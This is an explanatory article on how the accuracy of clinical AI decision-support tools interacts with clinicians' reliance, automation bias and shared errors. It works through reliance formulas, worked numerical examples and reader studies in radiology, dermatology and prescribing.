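# How AI accuracy affects clinicians' decisions, and why more accurate systems can still cause harmful errors

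## AI advice in clinical decisions and the ways it can go wrong

Clinical decision support is software that advises a health professional about a particular patient. Older systems apply fixed rules, such as warning when two drugs interact badly. Many newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) models trained on large numbers of past cases to estimate from a scan or a record whether a new patient has a disease. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had cleared some 1,400 AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology, according to Knowable Magazine. With few exceptions, the clinician still makes the final decision. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician's new role as reviewing what a machine has produced and accepting, rejecting or revising it.

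The AI system is usually right, and a more accurate system usually leads to fewer mistakes overall. It will still be wrong about some patients, and whether they are harmed depends on how the clinician responds to the wrong advice.

A radiologist reads a chest CT and finds nothing abnormal, but the software has marked a small spot in the right lung as a possible nodule. She may have overlooked a nodule, or the software may have marked a blood vessel, and she has to decide which without knowing why the software marked the spot. The reverse can happen on a head CT. She half suspects a small bleed, the software doesn't flag one, and she signs the scan off as normal.

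### What the clinician sees, and when

An AI system's output may be a label, such as a BI-RADS category (the standard scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of breast cancer). It may be a score, such as a percentage risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that triggers an alarm above a set value. Detection software marks a region of the image. Language models such as GPT-4 return text, typically a list of possible diagnoses with reasons.

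The form of AI advice matters because it determines how much effort checking takes. An endoscopist can easily look again at a marked polyp. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinicians working with AI. He suspects that this explains why AI has helped doctors more in some tasks than in others, though no trial in his review tested the idea.

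The timing of AI advice also varies. Colonoscopy software marks polyps during the procedure, and a prescribing alert appears once the doctor has entered the drug. A sepsis alarm goes off without anyone requesting it, while a language model answers only when someone types a question. Some experiments require participants to commit to an answer before they see the advice. When the marks are on the image from the start, nobody, including the clinician, knows what the clinician would have concluded without them.

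### Counting a system's errors

AI accuracy is the share of cases in which the system's own output is correct, measured without a clinician. It does not distinguish between false negatives, where the system misses a disease that is present, and false positives, where it reports one that is absent. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The number of each kind of mistake also depends on prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the disease.

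*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) repeats a standard example from breast screening, which assumes a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a prevalence of 1%. Among 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and the test detects 8 of them. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 women without cancer. Of the 107 women flagged, only about 7% have cancer. Physicians often greatly overestimate this percentage because they confuse it with the sensitivity.

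Now suppose a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, uses the same test with the same sensitivity and specificity, although these may differ in practice.

| Per 1,000 patients | Screening, 1% prevalence | Clinic, 20% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 10 | 200 |
| Disease found | 8 | 160 |
| Disease missed | 2 | 40 |
| False alarms | 99 | 80 |
| Flagged patients who have the disease | 7.5% | 66.7% |
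| AI accuracy | 89.9% | 88.0% |

AI accuracy is nearly the same across the columns, but nearly all the mistakes in screening are false alarms, while a third of those in the clinic are missed disease. A program that never flagged anyone would miss all ten cancers in the screening group, yet its accuracy there would be 99%, nine percentage points higher than the real test's.

Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the alarm threshold. Suppose a model gives risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two patients with sepsis, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 to five patients without it. With the threshold at 0.35, the model catches both septic patients but raises two false alarms, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 60%. At 0.7, it raises no false alarms but misses one septic patient, so sensitivity is 50% and specificity is 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity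 against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. The seven patients form ten such pairs, and the model ranks eight of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.8. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

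An AUC does not account for the alarm threshold or the prevalence of the condition, so a ward cannot use it alone to predict how many alarms to expect or how many will be correct. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals had installed before any outsider evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospitalisations, the model had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Those figures imply roughly 66 cases of sepsis per 1,000 hospitalisations, of which the model detected about 22 and missed 44, while raising about 160 false alarms. Staff had not recognised how poorly the model performed. Sánchez argues that nobody can judge performance across a population by seeing alerts one patient at a time, as staff do.

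Researchers use terms such as sensitivity and specificity both for software alone and for clinicians working with it, which can cause confusion. The Swedish MASAI trial randomised about 106,000 women to mammography with AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI-supported results measure the accuracy of screening by radiologists who used the software, not the accuracy of the software alone. A clinician's unaided accuracy is the share of cases she gets right without seeing the AI's output, and her assisted accuracy is the share she gets right after seeing it.

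None of these figures shows which patients the errors affect. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer at Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. If the patient moved in 100 of every 1,000 scans, the tool could be wrong on 30 of those and only 20 of the other 900, and its maker could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy.

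### Four combinations of clinician and AI

Clinicians and software also tend to make mistakes on different patients. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical tool that detects 95% of lung nodules where radiologists detect 90%. The radiologists would still find some of the nodules that the tool missed. For any one patient, average accuracy matters less than whether the radiologist or the tool is right about that scan. The clinician's first opinion and the AI's output can combine in four ways, each of which can end well or badly.

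| Clinician's first opinion | AI output | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The clinician keeps the correct answer | The clinician abandons the correct answer despite the AI's support |
| Right | Wrong | The clinician overrides the AI | Induced error: the clinician switches to the AI's wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | Corrected error: the clinician switches to the AI's correct answer | The clinician rejects the AI and stays wrong |
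| Wrong | Wrong | A second look leads the clinician to the correct answer anyway | The decision stays wrong; if both made the same mistake, their agreement looks like evidence (false confirmation) |

Reliance is the probability that the clinician's final decision follows the AI's advice. Over-reliance means following the advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A corrected error is a case the clinician would have got wrong alone but gets right with the AI. An induced error is a case the clinician would have got right alone but gets wrong with the AI.

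Counting how often clinician and machine agree does not measure reliance. When the first opinion and the AI's output coincide, von Felten and colleagues note, an observer cannot tell whether the person followed the machine or simply thought the same. They therefore count only cases in which one was right and the other wrong, a method they take from Schemmer and colleagues. (Their own experiment used 46 lay people online, so it supplies a way of counting and no estimate for clinicians.)

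Suppose a radiologist's first reading was wrong and the AI's was right on 20 scans, and she switched to the AI's reading on 15 of them. Her relative AI-reliance is 15/20, or 0.75. On 10 other scans she was right and the AI was wrong, and she kept her own reading on 6, so her relative self-reliance is 0.6. A radiologist who always chose the correct reading would score 1 on both. With 15 errors corrected and 4 induced, the software reduced her total errors on these scans by 11, but it still harmed the four patients whose scans she would otherwise have read correctly.

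*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025) reported both helpful and harmful effects of invented AI advice on primary-care physicians and medical students diagnosing middle-ear disease. The index of overall technological impact was 1.4, where a value above 1 means that the advice helped more than it harmed. The index of automation bias was 1.2, where a value above 1 means that the advice misled participants towards wrong diagnoses. The index for clinging to one's own wrong answer was 0.94, just under the level that would signal a problem.

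### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

Acting on a wrong alert is an error of commission, as when a radiologist accepts the system's mark on a blood vessel and sends a healthy patient for more tests. Missing something because the system did not flag it is an error of omission, as when a radiologist overlooks a bleed on a head CT.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, counted both types of error in the same people. In the study, 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every case included one drug that was dangerous for that patient. In three cases the system offered no checks, in three it flagged the dangerous drug, and in three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one.

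With no alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases. Correct alerts cut that to 8%, and faulty alerts raised it to 78%. When given a false alert, students also withheld the safe drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% when there were no alerts. Errors of commission can therefore include withholding treatment. The program included a standard drug reference, and the researchers had told students to use it to double-check. The percentages do not carry over to current AI systems because these were simple simulated alerts in 2017, and in the faulty condition they were wrong every time.

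The omission effect does appear with AI prompts on images. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service judged 60 examinations with and without AI. Their median sensitivity on cancers the AI missed fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. He treats the result as only suggestive, since the group was small and the researchers had deliberately included many errors in the test set.

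Errors of omission are harder to observe than errors of commission. A clinician who waits for the AI's marks may never form an initial opinion about an unmarked region, so there is no change of mind to record. The resulting loss of accuracy is visible only when compared with unaided readings of similar cases. One cause is complacency, which means checking a system less because it has been reliable. AHRQ lists complacency separately from automation bias.

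Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The idea comes from aviation research of the 1990s. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised airliners fly test scenarios. They used the term for errors of omission and commission that arise when people let an automated cue replace careful looking and thinking. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a simpler experiment in which 80 students performed a simulated flight task, half of them with a monitoring aid that announced 94 of 100 events. The aided group did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 0.2 for the unaided group. They also followed an average of 3.9 of six directives that contradicted instruments they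 knew to be accurate. Lyell and colleagues recount how medical researchers later found errors of omission with computer-marked mammograms and errors of commission with automated readings of electrocardiograms. In *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which advisory programs count as medical devices, the FDA warns that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because the user has no time to consider other information, so it keeps software for critical, time-sensitive decisions under device regulation.

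## How total errors depend on AI accuracy and reliance

A clinician with an AI adviser can go wrong by following bad advice, or by rejecting the advice and making her own mistake. Let A be AI accuracy, p the clinician's unaided accuracy and R her reliance. The expected share of wrong decisions, E, is then

E = R(1−A) + (1−R)(1−p)

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time, and a clinician who is right 85% of the time follows its advice in 60% of cases. Out of 1,000 patients, she follows the advice for 600 and gets 60 wrong. She decides the other 400 herself and gets another 60 wrong. That makes 120 errors, compared with 150 if she had worked alone.

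The formula assumes that the clinician is just as likely to follow wrong advice as right advice. People are usually a little less likely to follow wrong advice, and some of the calculations below account for this.

### Two ways total error can rise

When a hospital replaces its software with a more accurate version, R and p may change as well. Clinicians may follow the new version more often, and they may read scans less carefully because they expect it to be right. Write R′ and p′ for the change in reliance and in the clinician's own accuracy per unit of AI accuracy. Differentiating the formula gives

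dE/dA = −R + R′(p−A) − (1−R)p′

A negative result means total error falls as the AI improves. The term −R is the direct benefit of better advice in the cases where the clinician follows it. The term R′(p−A) covers the cases she used to decide herself and now leaves to the AI. It adds errors if she is more accurate than the AI and removes them if she is less accurate. The term −(1−R)p′ covers the cases she still decides herself, and it adds errors if her own accuracy has dropped.

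Total error can therefore rise if reliance increases sharply while the AI is still less accurate than the clinician. Suppose an upgrade raises a system's accuracy from 70% to 75%, and clinicians who are right 85% of the time start following it in 60% of cases instead of 30%. Errors per 1,000 patients rise from 195 to 210 because clinicians now follow a less accurate system twice as often. A small improvement in the AI raises total error only if reliance grows faster than R/(p−A), where R is the current reliance rate, p is the clinician's accuracy and A is the AI's. In this example, reliance would have to grow by more than two percentage points for every point of AI accuracy. The closer the AI gets to the clinician's accuracy, the faster reliance has to grow to raise total error. Once the AI is more accurate than the clinician, extra reliance lowers total error.

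Total error can also rise as the AI improves if the clinician's own accuracy falls fast enough. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, the clinician still follows it in 60% of cases, and her accuracy on the cases she decides herself drops from 85% to 75%. Errors then rise from 120 to 130 per 1,000 cases. If R is the share of cases in which she follows the AI, and R stays constant, total error rises when her accuracy falls by more than R/(1−R) points for each point the AI gains. That threshold is 1.5 points when she follows the AI 60% of the time and 9 points when she follows it 90% of the time. If a system is already more accurate than the clinicians who use it, improving it can raise total error only by reducing their own accuracy or by leading them to follow it less.

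### Why the clinician's own accuracy might fall

Several theoretical models predict how much checking a sensible person would do, given that checking takes time. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), a person gains a reward for a right answer, incurs a penalty for a wrong one, and expends effort if she solves the problem herself, with all three measured in the same units. She accepts the AI's answer whenever her advantage in accuracy is smaller than the effort divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. If the effort is 1 and the reward and penalty add up to 20, she will defer to a system that is up to five percentage points less accurate than she is, even though she knows exactly how accurate it is. If the reward and penalty add up to 100, the margin falls to one point.

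Rewarding people for accuracy also gets more expensive as the AI improves. A reviewer who checks 1,000 outputs has 100 errors to find if the system is 90% accurate, but only 10 if it is 99% accurate, so the reward for each error found must be ten times as large to justify the same work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as AI accuracy approaches 100%.

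In one version of the model in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), effort drops abruptly when the AI's reliability rises past a threshold. Near that threshold, a slightly better system could cause a large fall in the clinician's own accuracy.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who has a fixed number of hours and wants to complete as many cases correctly as possible. Each case takes a fixed set-up time, and she then chooses how long to review the AI's output. A longer review makes her more likely to correct a mistake but leaves less time for other cases. If she knows how capable the AI is, a better AI never reduces the number of cases she completes correctly. If she overestimates its capability by enough, a better AI can reduce that number, even below what she would achieve alone. If she underestimates its capability, she still completes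 more cases correctly as the AI improves, but fewer than she could with an accurate estimate.

Correct cases per day are different from errors per patient, however, and a patient cares about the second. In Qi and Wang's model, the AI fails with probability e^(−αs), where s is its scale and α measures how well scale translates into performance on the task. A review of length t misses a failure with probability e^(−t). With a set-up time of t₀, the review time that maximises correct cases satisfies

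t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs+t)

The share of cases that end up wrong is e^(−αs−t), which by this equation equals 1/(t + t₀ + 1). A better AI makes a shorter review worthwhile, which increases this share. So errors per case rise as the AI improves, even though the worker has judged the AI correctly, until the AI is good enough for her to stop reviewing altogether.

With a set-up time of 9 units, for example, a worker alone spends about 2.5 further units on each case and gets 8.0% of cases wrong. With an AI that is 80% accurate, she cuts this further time to about 0.8 units and gets 9.3% wrong. At 90%, she stops reviewing and gets 10% wrong, but she completes 28% more cases than she would alone. Her error rate falls below the original 8% only when the AI is more than 92% accurate. If she believed the AI was 90% accurate when it was really 70%, she would also stop reviewing, get 30% of her cases wrong,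 and complete slightly fewer cases correctly than she would alone.

The rise in errors depends on the assumption that a worker values each additional correct case and sees no extra harm in a wrong one. Few clinicians think like that, though a long list of unread scans puts some pressure on them to do so. There is better evidence for the assumption that people put in less effort when a machine is reliable. For instance, students in Skitka's study missed events that their aid failed to announce.

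### A thousand decisions

Now suppose that an AI and a clinician each make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a scan shows a fracture. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the clinician is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the expected numbers are as follows.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 807.5 | 42.5 | 850 |
| Clinician wrong | 142.5 | 7.5 | 150 |
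| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The clinician and the AI disagree on 185 cases, and the AI is right in 142.5 of these, or 77%. If the clinician can't tell from the case which of them is wrong, she does best to defer. With an AI that is right only 80% of the time, they would disagree on 290 cases and the AI would be right in 41% of them, so she would do better to keep her own answer. The AI is more likely than the clinician to be right in a disagreement whenever its accuracy (A) is greater than hers (p).

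Always deferring to the 95% accurate system cuts her errors from 150 to 50, of which about 42 are induced errors. This approach produces the most induced errors of any way of using the advice, but it also produces the fewest total errors when she has no clues about particular cases.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, count reliance only where the person and the AI disagree. They compare the person's results with a baseline of always following whichever of the two is better overall. To beat that baseline, the person has to keep her own judgment in the right disagreements. They therefore separate two kinds of loss. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it on the wrong cases.

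The 1,000 decisions show why the two losses need separating. A clinician who always knew whether she or the AI was right would follow the AI in 77% of disagreements and make 7.5 errors. A clinician who followed it equally often, but chose when to do so at random, would make 73 errors, more than if she had always deferred. Her entire loss is discrimination loss, because she follows the AI as often as the ideal clinician does. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a more extreme example, in which an AI is right in two-thirds of cases and people follow it in two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%, depending on whether they override its right answers or its wrong ones.

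People are not very good at telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions. Four of the datasets were medical (two on skin cancer and two on colonoscopy). When the AI disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. The next table applies those rates to the 1,000 decisions and compares the results with those from other ways of using the advice.

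| How the clinician uses the advice | Corrected errors | Induced errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Switches at the rates Berger and colleagues found | 48.5 | 8.5 | 110 |
| Follows it in a random 77% of disagreements | 110 | 33 | 73 |
| Always defers | 142.5 | 42.5 | 50 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 142.5 | 0 | 7.5 |

At those rates, she makes only a fifth as many induced errors as a clinician who always defers, but more than twice as many errors in total. The comparison is rough because the studies behind the ten datasets date from 2019 to 2024 and used older systems, which were right 77% of the time on average. People may well follow a 95% accurate system more readily. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which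 it had low confidence. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. These percentages cover all the low-confidence questions, not only disagreements, so they can't be compared directly with those of Berger and colleagues. Still, people followed the AI much more often, and seem to have been hardly any better at telling good advice from bad.

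*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) grants that people who follow an accurate system on everything may perform better, but argues that they are merely complying, not relying on it appropriately. This objection has some merit in medicine, because a clinician who always defers contributes nothing to the decision, and the hospital might wrongly count her as a safeguard. But overriding the AI more often would make her a better safeguard only if she could tell when to do it. In the example, an override made without any sign that the AI is wrong has a 77% chance of replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

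### How many of the AI's errors get through

A more accurate system makes fewer errors, but clinicians may follow a larger share of them. Suppose they follow 40% of the errors of a 90% accurate system. Out of 1,000 cases, the system gets 100 wrong and 40 of those errors get through. A 95% accurate system makes only 50 errors, so more than 40 get through only if clinicians follow over 80% of them. In general, when accuracy goes from A₁ to A₂ and clinicians used to follow a share f₁ of the errors, the break-even share is

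f₂ = f₁(1−A₁)/(1−A₂)

For an improvement from 90% to 92% accuracy, this threshold is 50%, which clinicians might easily exceed. For an improvement to 96%, it is 100%. A system more accurate than that makes fewer than 40 errors in 1,000 cases, so clinicians cannot let more errors through than before, even if they never check its output.

At the break-even point, the same number of errors get through with either system, but a clinician has a 60% chance of catching a given mistake by the 90% accurate system and only a 20% chance with the 95% accurate one. If the more accurate system's errors fall mostly on one kind of patient, that group can be worse off even though the total is the same.

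Clinicians can also accept more AI errors while making fewer errors in total, because a more accurate system corrects more of their own mistakes. For example, the clinician with 85% accuracy might, when she disagrees with the 90% accurate system, follow it 60% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. With the 95% accurate system, she might follow it 90% of the time in either case. Her induced errors, the wrong decisions she would have avoided without the system, would then rise from 34 to 38 per 1,000, while her total errors would fall from 103 to 60.

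### Shared mistakes

The examples so far have assumed that the clinician and the AI make independent errors. In practice, a blurred scan or an unusual presentation may mislead both, and the datasets of Berger and colleagues contain such overlap. Suppose the clinician and the 95% accurate AI are both wrong on 30 of the 1,000 cases instead of 7.5.

Always deferring still produces 50 errors, since that number depends only on the AI's accuracy. It remains the best rule for a clinician without clues, because the AI is now right in 120 of the 140 disagreements (86%). But only 20 of the 50 errors are now induced errors, and the other 30 are false confirmations. Even a clinician who settled every disagreement correctly would make 30 errors, compared with 7.5 if errors were independent. Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is correct. The clinician and the AI are wrong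 in 3.5% of the cases on which they agree, compared with 0.9% with independent errors.

Clinicians may not allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by six, which raises the probability to 40%. An AI system then flags the patient based only on the same blood test, so the probability should stay at 40%. A doctor who treats the flag as independent evidence of the same strength will multiply the odds by six again and arrive at 80%.

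Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, call this mistake correlation neglect and work out when it makes advice harmful. In their model, the benefit of AI assistance is the value of the information the person did not already have, minus a penalty for misusing it. If the person and the AI share little information, the advice helps even someone who neglects the correlation. With a moderate overlap, weak AI makes this person's decisions worse and strong AI makes them better. With a large overlap, the best arrangement is for either the person or the AI to decide alone. Accurate information would never harm a perfectly rational person, who could always ignore the advice, but it can harm someone who counts the same evidence twice.

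Total errors also depend on whether the AI's mistakes fall on cases the clinician would have checked. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers a user who accepts some recommendations at once and works through the others herself, which takes longer but gives a more reliable answer. Making the AI more accurate on the cases she works through herself doesn't improve the result. A less accurate model can therefore be more useful if it lets her safely accept more recommendations without checking.

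### Unequal harm

The formula for E weights all errors equally, but a missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patients have the disease. The AI misses 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms, for 50 errors and the same 95% accuracy as before. The clinician misses 10 and raises 140 false alarms, for 150 errors and the same 85% accuracy. If each missed case is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the AI's errors do as much harm as 320 false alarms and the clinician's as much as 240.

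| Rule | Missed disease | False alarms | Total errors | Harm, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician decides alone | 10 | 140 | 150 | 240 |
| Clinician always defers to the AI | 30 | 20 | 50 | 320 |
| Clinician acts if either finds disease | 3 | 157 | 160 | 187 |

(The last row assumes that the two make independent errors among the patients with the disease, and also among those without it.)

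Always deferring removes two-thirds of the errors but increases the harm by a third, and the rule that does the least harm makes the most errors. This result depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If it is less than six times as bad, always deferring does less harm than the clinician does alone. A clinician who knows only that the AI is "95% accurate" cannot tell which rule to use. Guo and colleagues handle this by scoring each decision by its payoff instead of counting it as right or wrong.

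### A simulation of how accurate the AI must be

*Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how accurate an AI system must be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen level. The simulation treats reliance as a linear function of AI accuracy, the nurse's experience and the complexity of the task. It calculates error as reliance times the AI's error rate, R(1−A). This leaves out the errors nurses make after rejecting the advice, (1−R)(1−p), so it assumes that a nurse who rejects the advice is always right.

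Tajima fitted the line to nine data points from three experiments with 3,502 participants. Seven come from two experiments in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), and two come from a later experiment by Lu and Yin. The fitted slope is 0.201, so reliance rises by only about two percentage points when AI accuracy rises by ten.

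For a novice nurse with a complex task, the predicted error rate is 41% when the AI is right 50% of the time, 26% when it is right 70% of the time and 9% when it is right 90% of the time. The AI must be at least 89% accurate to keep errors below 10% and at least 78% accurate to keep them below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task, these thresholds are 81% and 54%. The novice thresholds depend little on the fitted slope, because the simulated novice follows 82% to 94% of the AI's recommendations, and a nurse who followed all of them would need similar accuracies of 90% and 80% for the same targets.

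Tajima also finds that predicted error falls steadily as the AI improves, with no peak at intermediate accuracy. If reliance is a + bA, where A is the AI's accuracy, then error is (a + bA)(1−A), which peaks at A = (b−a)/2b. For the novice with a complex task, a is about 0.67 and b about 0.30, so there is no peak at any possible accuracy. For a peak above 50% accuracy, a would have to be negative, so reliance would have to grow more than in proportion to accuracy. For example, if clinicians followed a 60% accurate system 20% of the time and a 90% accurate one 90% of the time, with a straight line in between, error would rise from 8% to about 14% and then fall to 9%, a pattern that does not appear in the nine data points.

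They are weak evidence about nurses, though. The participants were lay people recruited online, who predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. Tajima assumed the four coefficients for experience, task complexity and their interactions with AI accuracy instead of estimating them from data. The slope is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.234. Fitting each experiment separately gives slopes of 0.023, 0.037 and 0.158. The pooled slope is steeper than all three, so part of it must reflect differences between the experiments rather than people's response to accuracy. A flatter slope would make a peak even less likely. Tajima puts current language models' accuracy on complex clinical tasks at 0.5 to 0.7, but that range relies on papers from 2024, one of them about GPT-4, and newer models may do better.

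Tajima also ran the simulation with the full formula, which includes the clinician's own errors. This made little difference for novices with complex tasks. Even if their own judgement was right only 60% of the time, the AI accuracy needed to keep total errors below 10% rose only from 0.89 to 0.92. It made a bigger difference for experienced nurses with simple tasks. The simulated nurses follow even a perfect AI only 57% of the time, so their own mistakes limit how far total error can fall. If they are right 80% of the time by themselves, total error cannot fall below 8.6%, and if they are right 70% of the time or less, no AI system can bring it below 10%.

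Both versions of the simulation keep the clinician's own accuracy fixed as the AI improves. They can therefore show whether growing reliance produces a peak in errors, but not whether errors increase because clinicians check less carefully.

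## Experiments that compared more and less accurate AI

Most reader studies compare how clinicians perform with and without a single AI system. They can show whether that system helps, but not what effect a more accurate one would have. A few experiments have varied the AI's accuracy, either giving two groups of clinicians different systems or giving the same clinicians both. All but one of the clinical experiments below date from before 2025 and used systems that are now old.

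### Average performance

In *Effect of human-AI Interaction on detection of malignant lung nodules*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2023) asked 20 thoracic radiologists and 10 residents (doctors training in radiology) to look for lung cancer on 120 chest radiographs, half of them from patients with cancer. After a first session without AI, the researchers divided the readers into two groups that had done equally well. Each group then read the same radiographs again with a different AI model, and none of the readers knew that there were two models. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *High Accuracy AI Improves Lung Cancer Detection* (2023), one model was trained on a full set of images and the other on only 10% of it.

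The researchers reported each model's accuracy separately for easy, intermediate and hard radiographs. Their figures fit a split of 82 easy, 20 intermediate and 18 hard, which would mean that the better model was right on 106 of the 120 radiographs (88%) and the weaker one on 92 (77%). Readers who used the better model raised their AUC from 0.77 to 0.82. They found 63% of the cancers instead of 53%, and their specificity rose from 88% to 94%. Readers who used the weaker model stayed at an AUC of 0.75, and neither their sensitivity nor their specificity improved.

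*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested a much wider gap in accuracy. In the online experiment, 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians looked at photographs of skin disease and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. If the AI suggested a different diagnosis, the physician could ignore it, add it to the list or put it at the top. Half the physicians, chosen at random, received suggestions from a real model that was right on 47% of the images. The others received suggestions from an artificial version that was right on 84%. The researchers made this version by correcting a random selection of about two-thirds of the real model's mistakes.

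On the eight diseases that made up most of the test, the dermatologists' leading diagnosis was right 27% of the time without AI and 36% with the weaker version. The primary-care physicians improved from 13% to 22%. The stronger version added about eight more percentage points, so the primary-care physicians who used it outperformed unaided dermatologists. All these scores are low because the physicians had one photograph and no medical history. They also had to name the disease unprompted, while the model chose among nine labels, so its accuracy isn't directly comparable to theirs.

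In *Elbow trauma in children*, Rozwag, Valentini and colleagues (2023) gave eight radiologists two AI models. The radiologists read X-rays of 120 children with injured elbows twice, two months apart, using a different model each time. They recorded an opinion before and after seeing the model's output. The two models had performed almost equally well on images from the X-ray machine that supplied their training data, with AUCs of 0.983 and 0.975. On the 120 test cases, which came from another machine, the first model was right 82.5% of the time and the second 69.2%. Most of the second model's mistakes were false alarms, which it raised for 32 of the 61 children with normal X-rays.

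With the first model, the radiologists' sensitivity rose from 82% to 88% and their specificity stayed at 89%. With the second model, their specificity fell from 86% to 83%, and the rise in their sensitivity from 83% to 85% could have been due to chance.

| Study and measure | Weaker AI's accuracy | Readers before and after | Stronger AI's accuracy | Readers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
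| Lee and colleagues, AUC | 77% | 0.75 → 0.75 | 88% | 0.77 → 0.82 |
| Groh and colleagues, primary-care physicians' leading diagnosis | 47% | 13% → 22% | 84% | 13% → about 31% |
| Rozwag and colleagues, accuracy | 69% | 85% → 84% | 83% | 86% → 88% |

In all three experiments, the more accurate AI led to better decisions on average. None found that the more accurate AI increased total error.

Chang Min Park, who led the chest radiograph study, went further in the RSNA release, saying that AI helps radiologists only when it performs at least as well as they do. The elbow study is a counterexample. Its better model was less accurate than the radiologists (82.5% against 86%) but still improved their accuracy. A less accurate model can help if readers tend to follow it when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. However, the improvement was only two percentage points, and with eight readers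 it barely reached statistical significance.

Later research on lung nodules has mostly tested whether AI helps at all. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, found that AI assistance improved radiologists' sensitivity for nodules on CT scans. Four of the five studies that counted false positives per scan recorded more with AI. The meta-analysis doesn't compare more and less accurate systems, so it can't confirm or overturn what Lee and colleagues found.

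AI can also raise clinicians' average accuracy while helping some patients more than others. The dermatology model was about equally accurate on light and dark skin (56% and 58% for the weaker version on the eight main diseases). Without AI, primary-care physicians' leading diagnoses were three percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The weaker version's suggestions made these physicians more accurate overall but widened the gap by five points. Groh and colleagues found no significant widening among dermatologists. They suggest that the primary-care physicians knew less about which diseases they could rule out on dark skin, and so made worse use of equally good advice. An audit of the model alone would not have revealed the wider gap.

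### How readily clinicians follow each system

In the chest radiograph study, readers changed their original reading to follow the better model in 224 of 334 cases (67%) and to follow the weaker model in 229 of 386 (59%). These cases are most likely those in which the reader's first answer differed from the AI's. Each group of 15 readers made 1,800 readings in total, so the readers changed only about one reading in eight. News coverage such as *AI improves lung cancer detection on chest radiographs* (Morton, 2023) gave the percentages without their denominators, which makes it sound as if the readers had changed most of their decisions.

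The more accurate model disagreed with its readers less often, but they changed their readings to match it in a larger share of those disagreements. As a result, the two groups changed almost the same number of readings.

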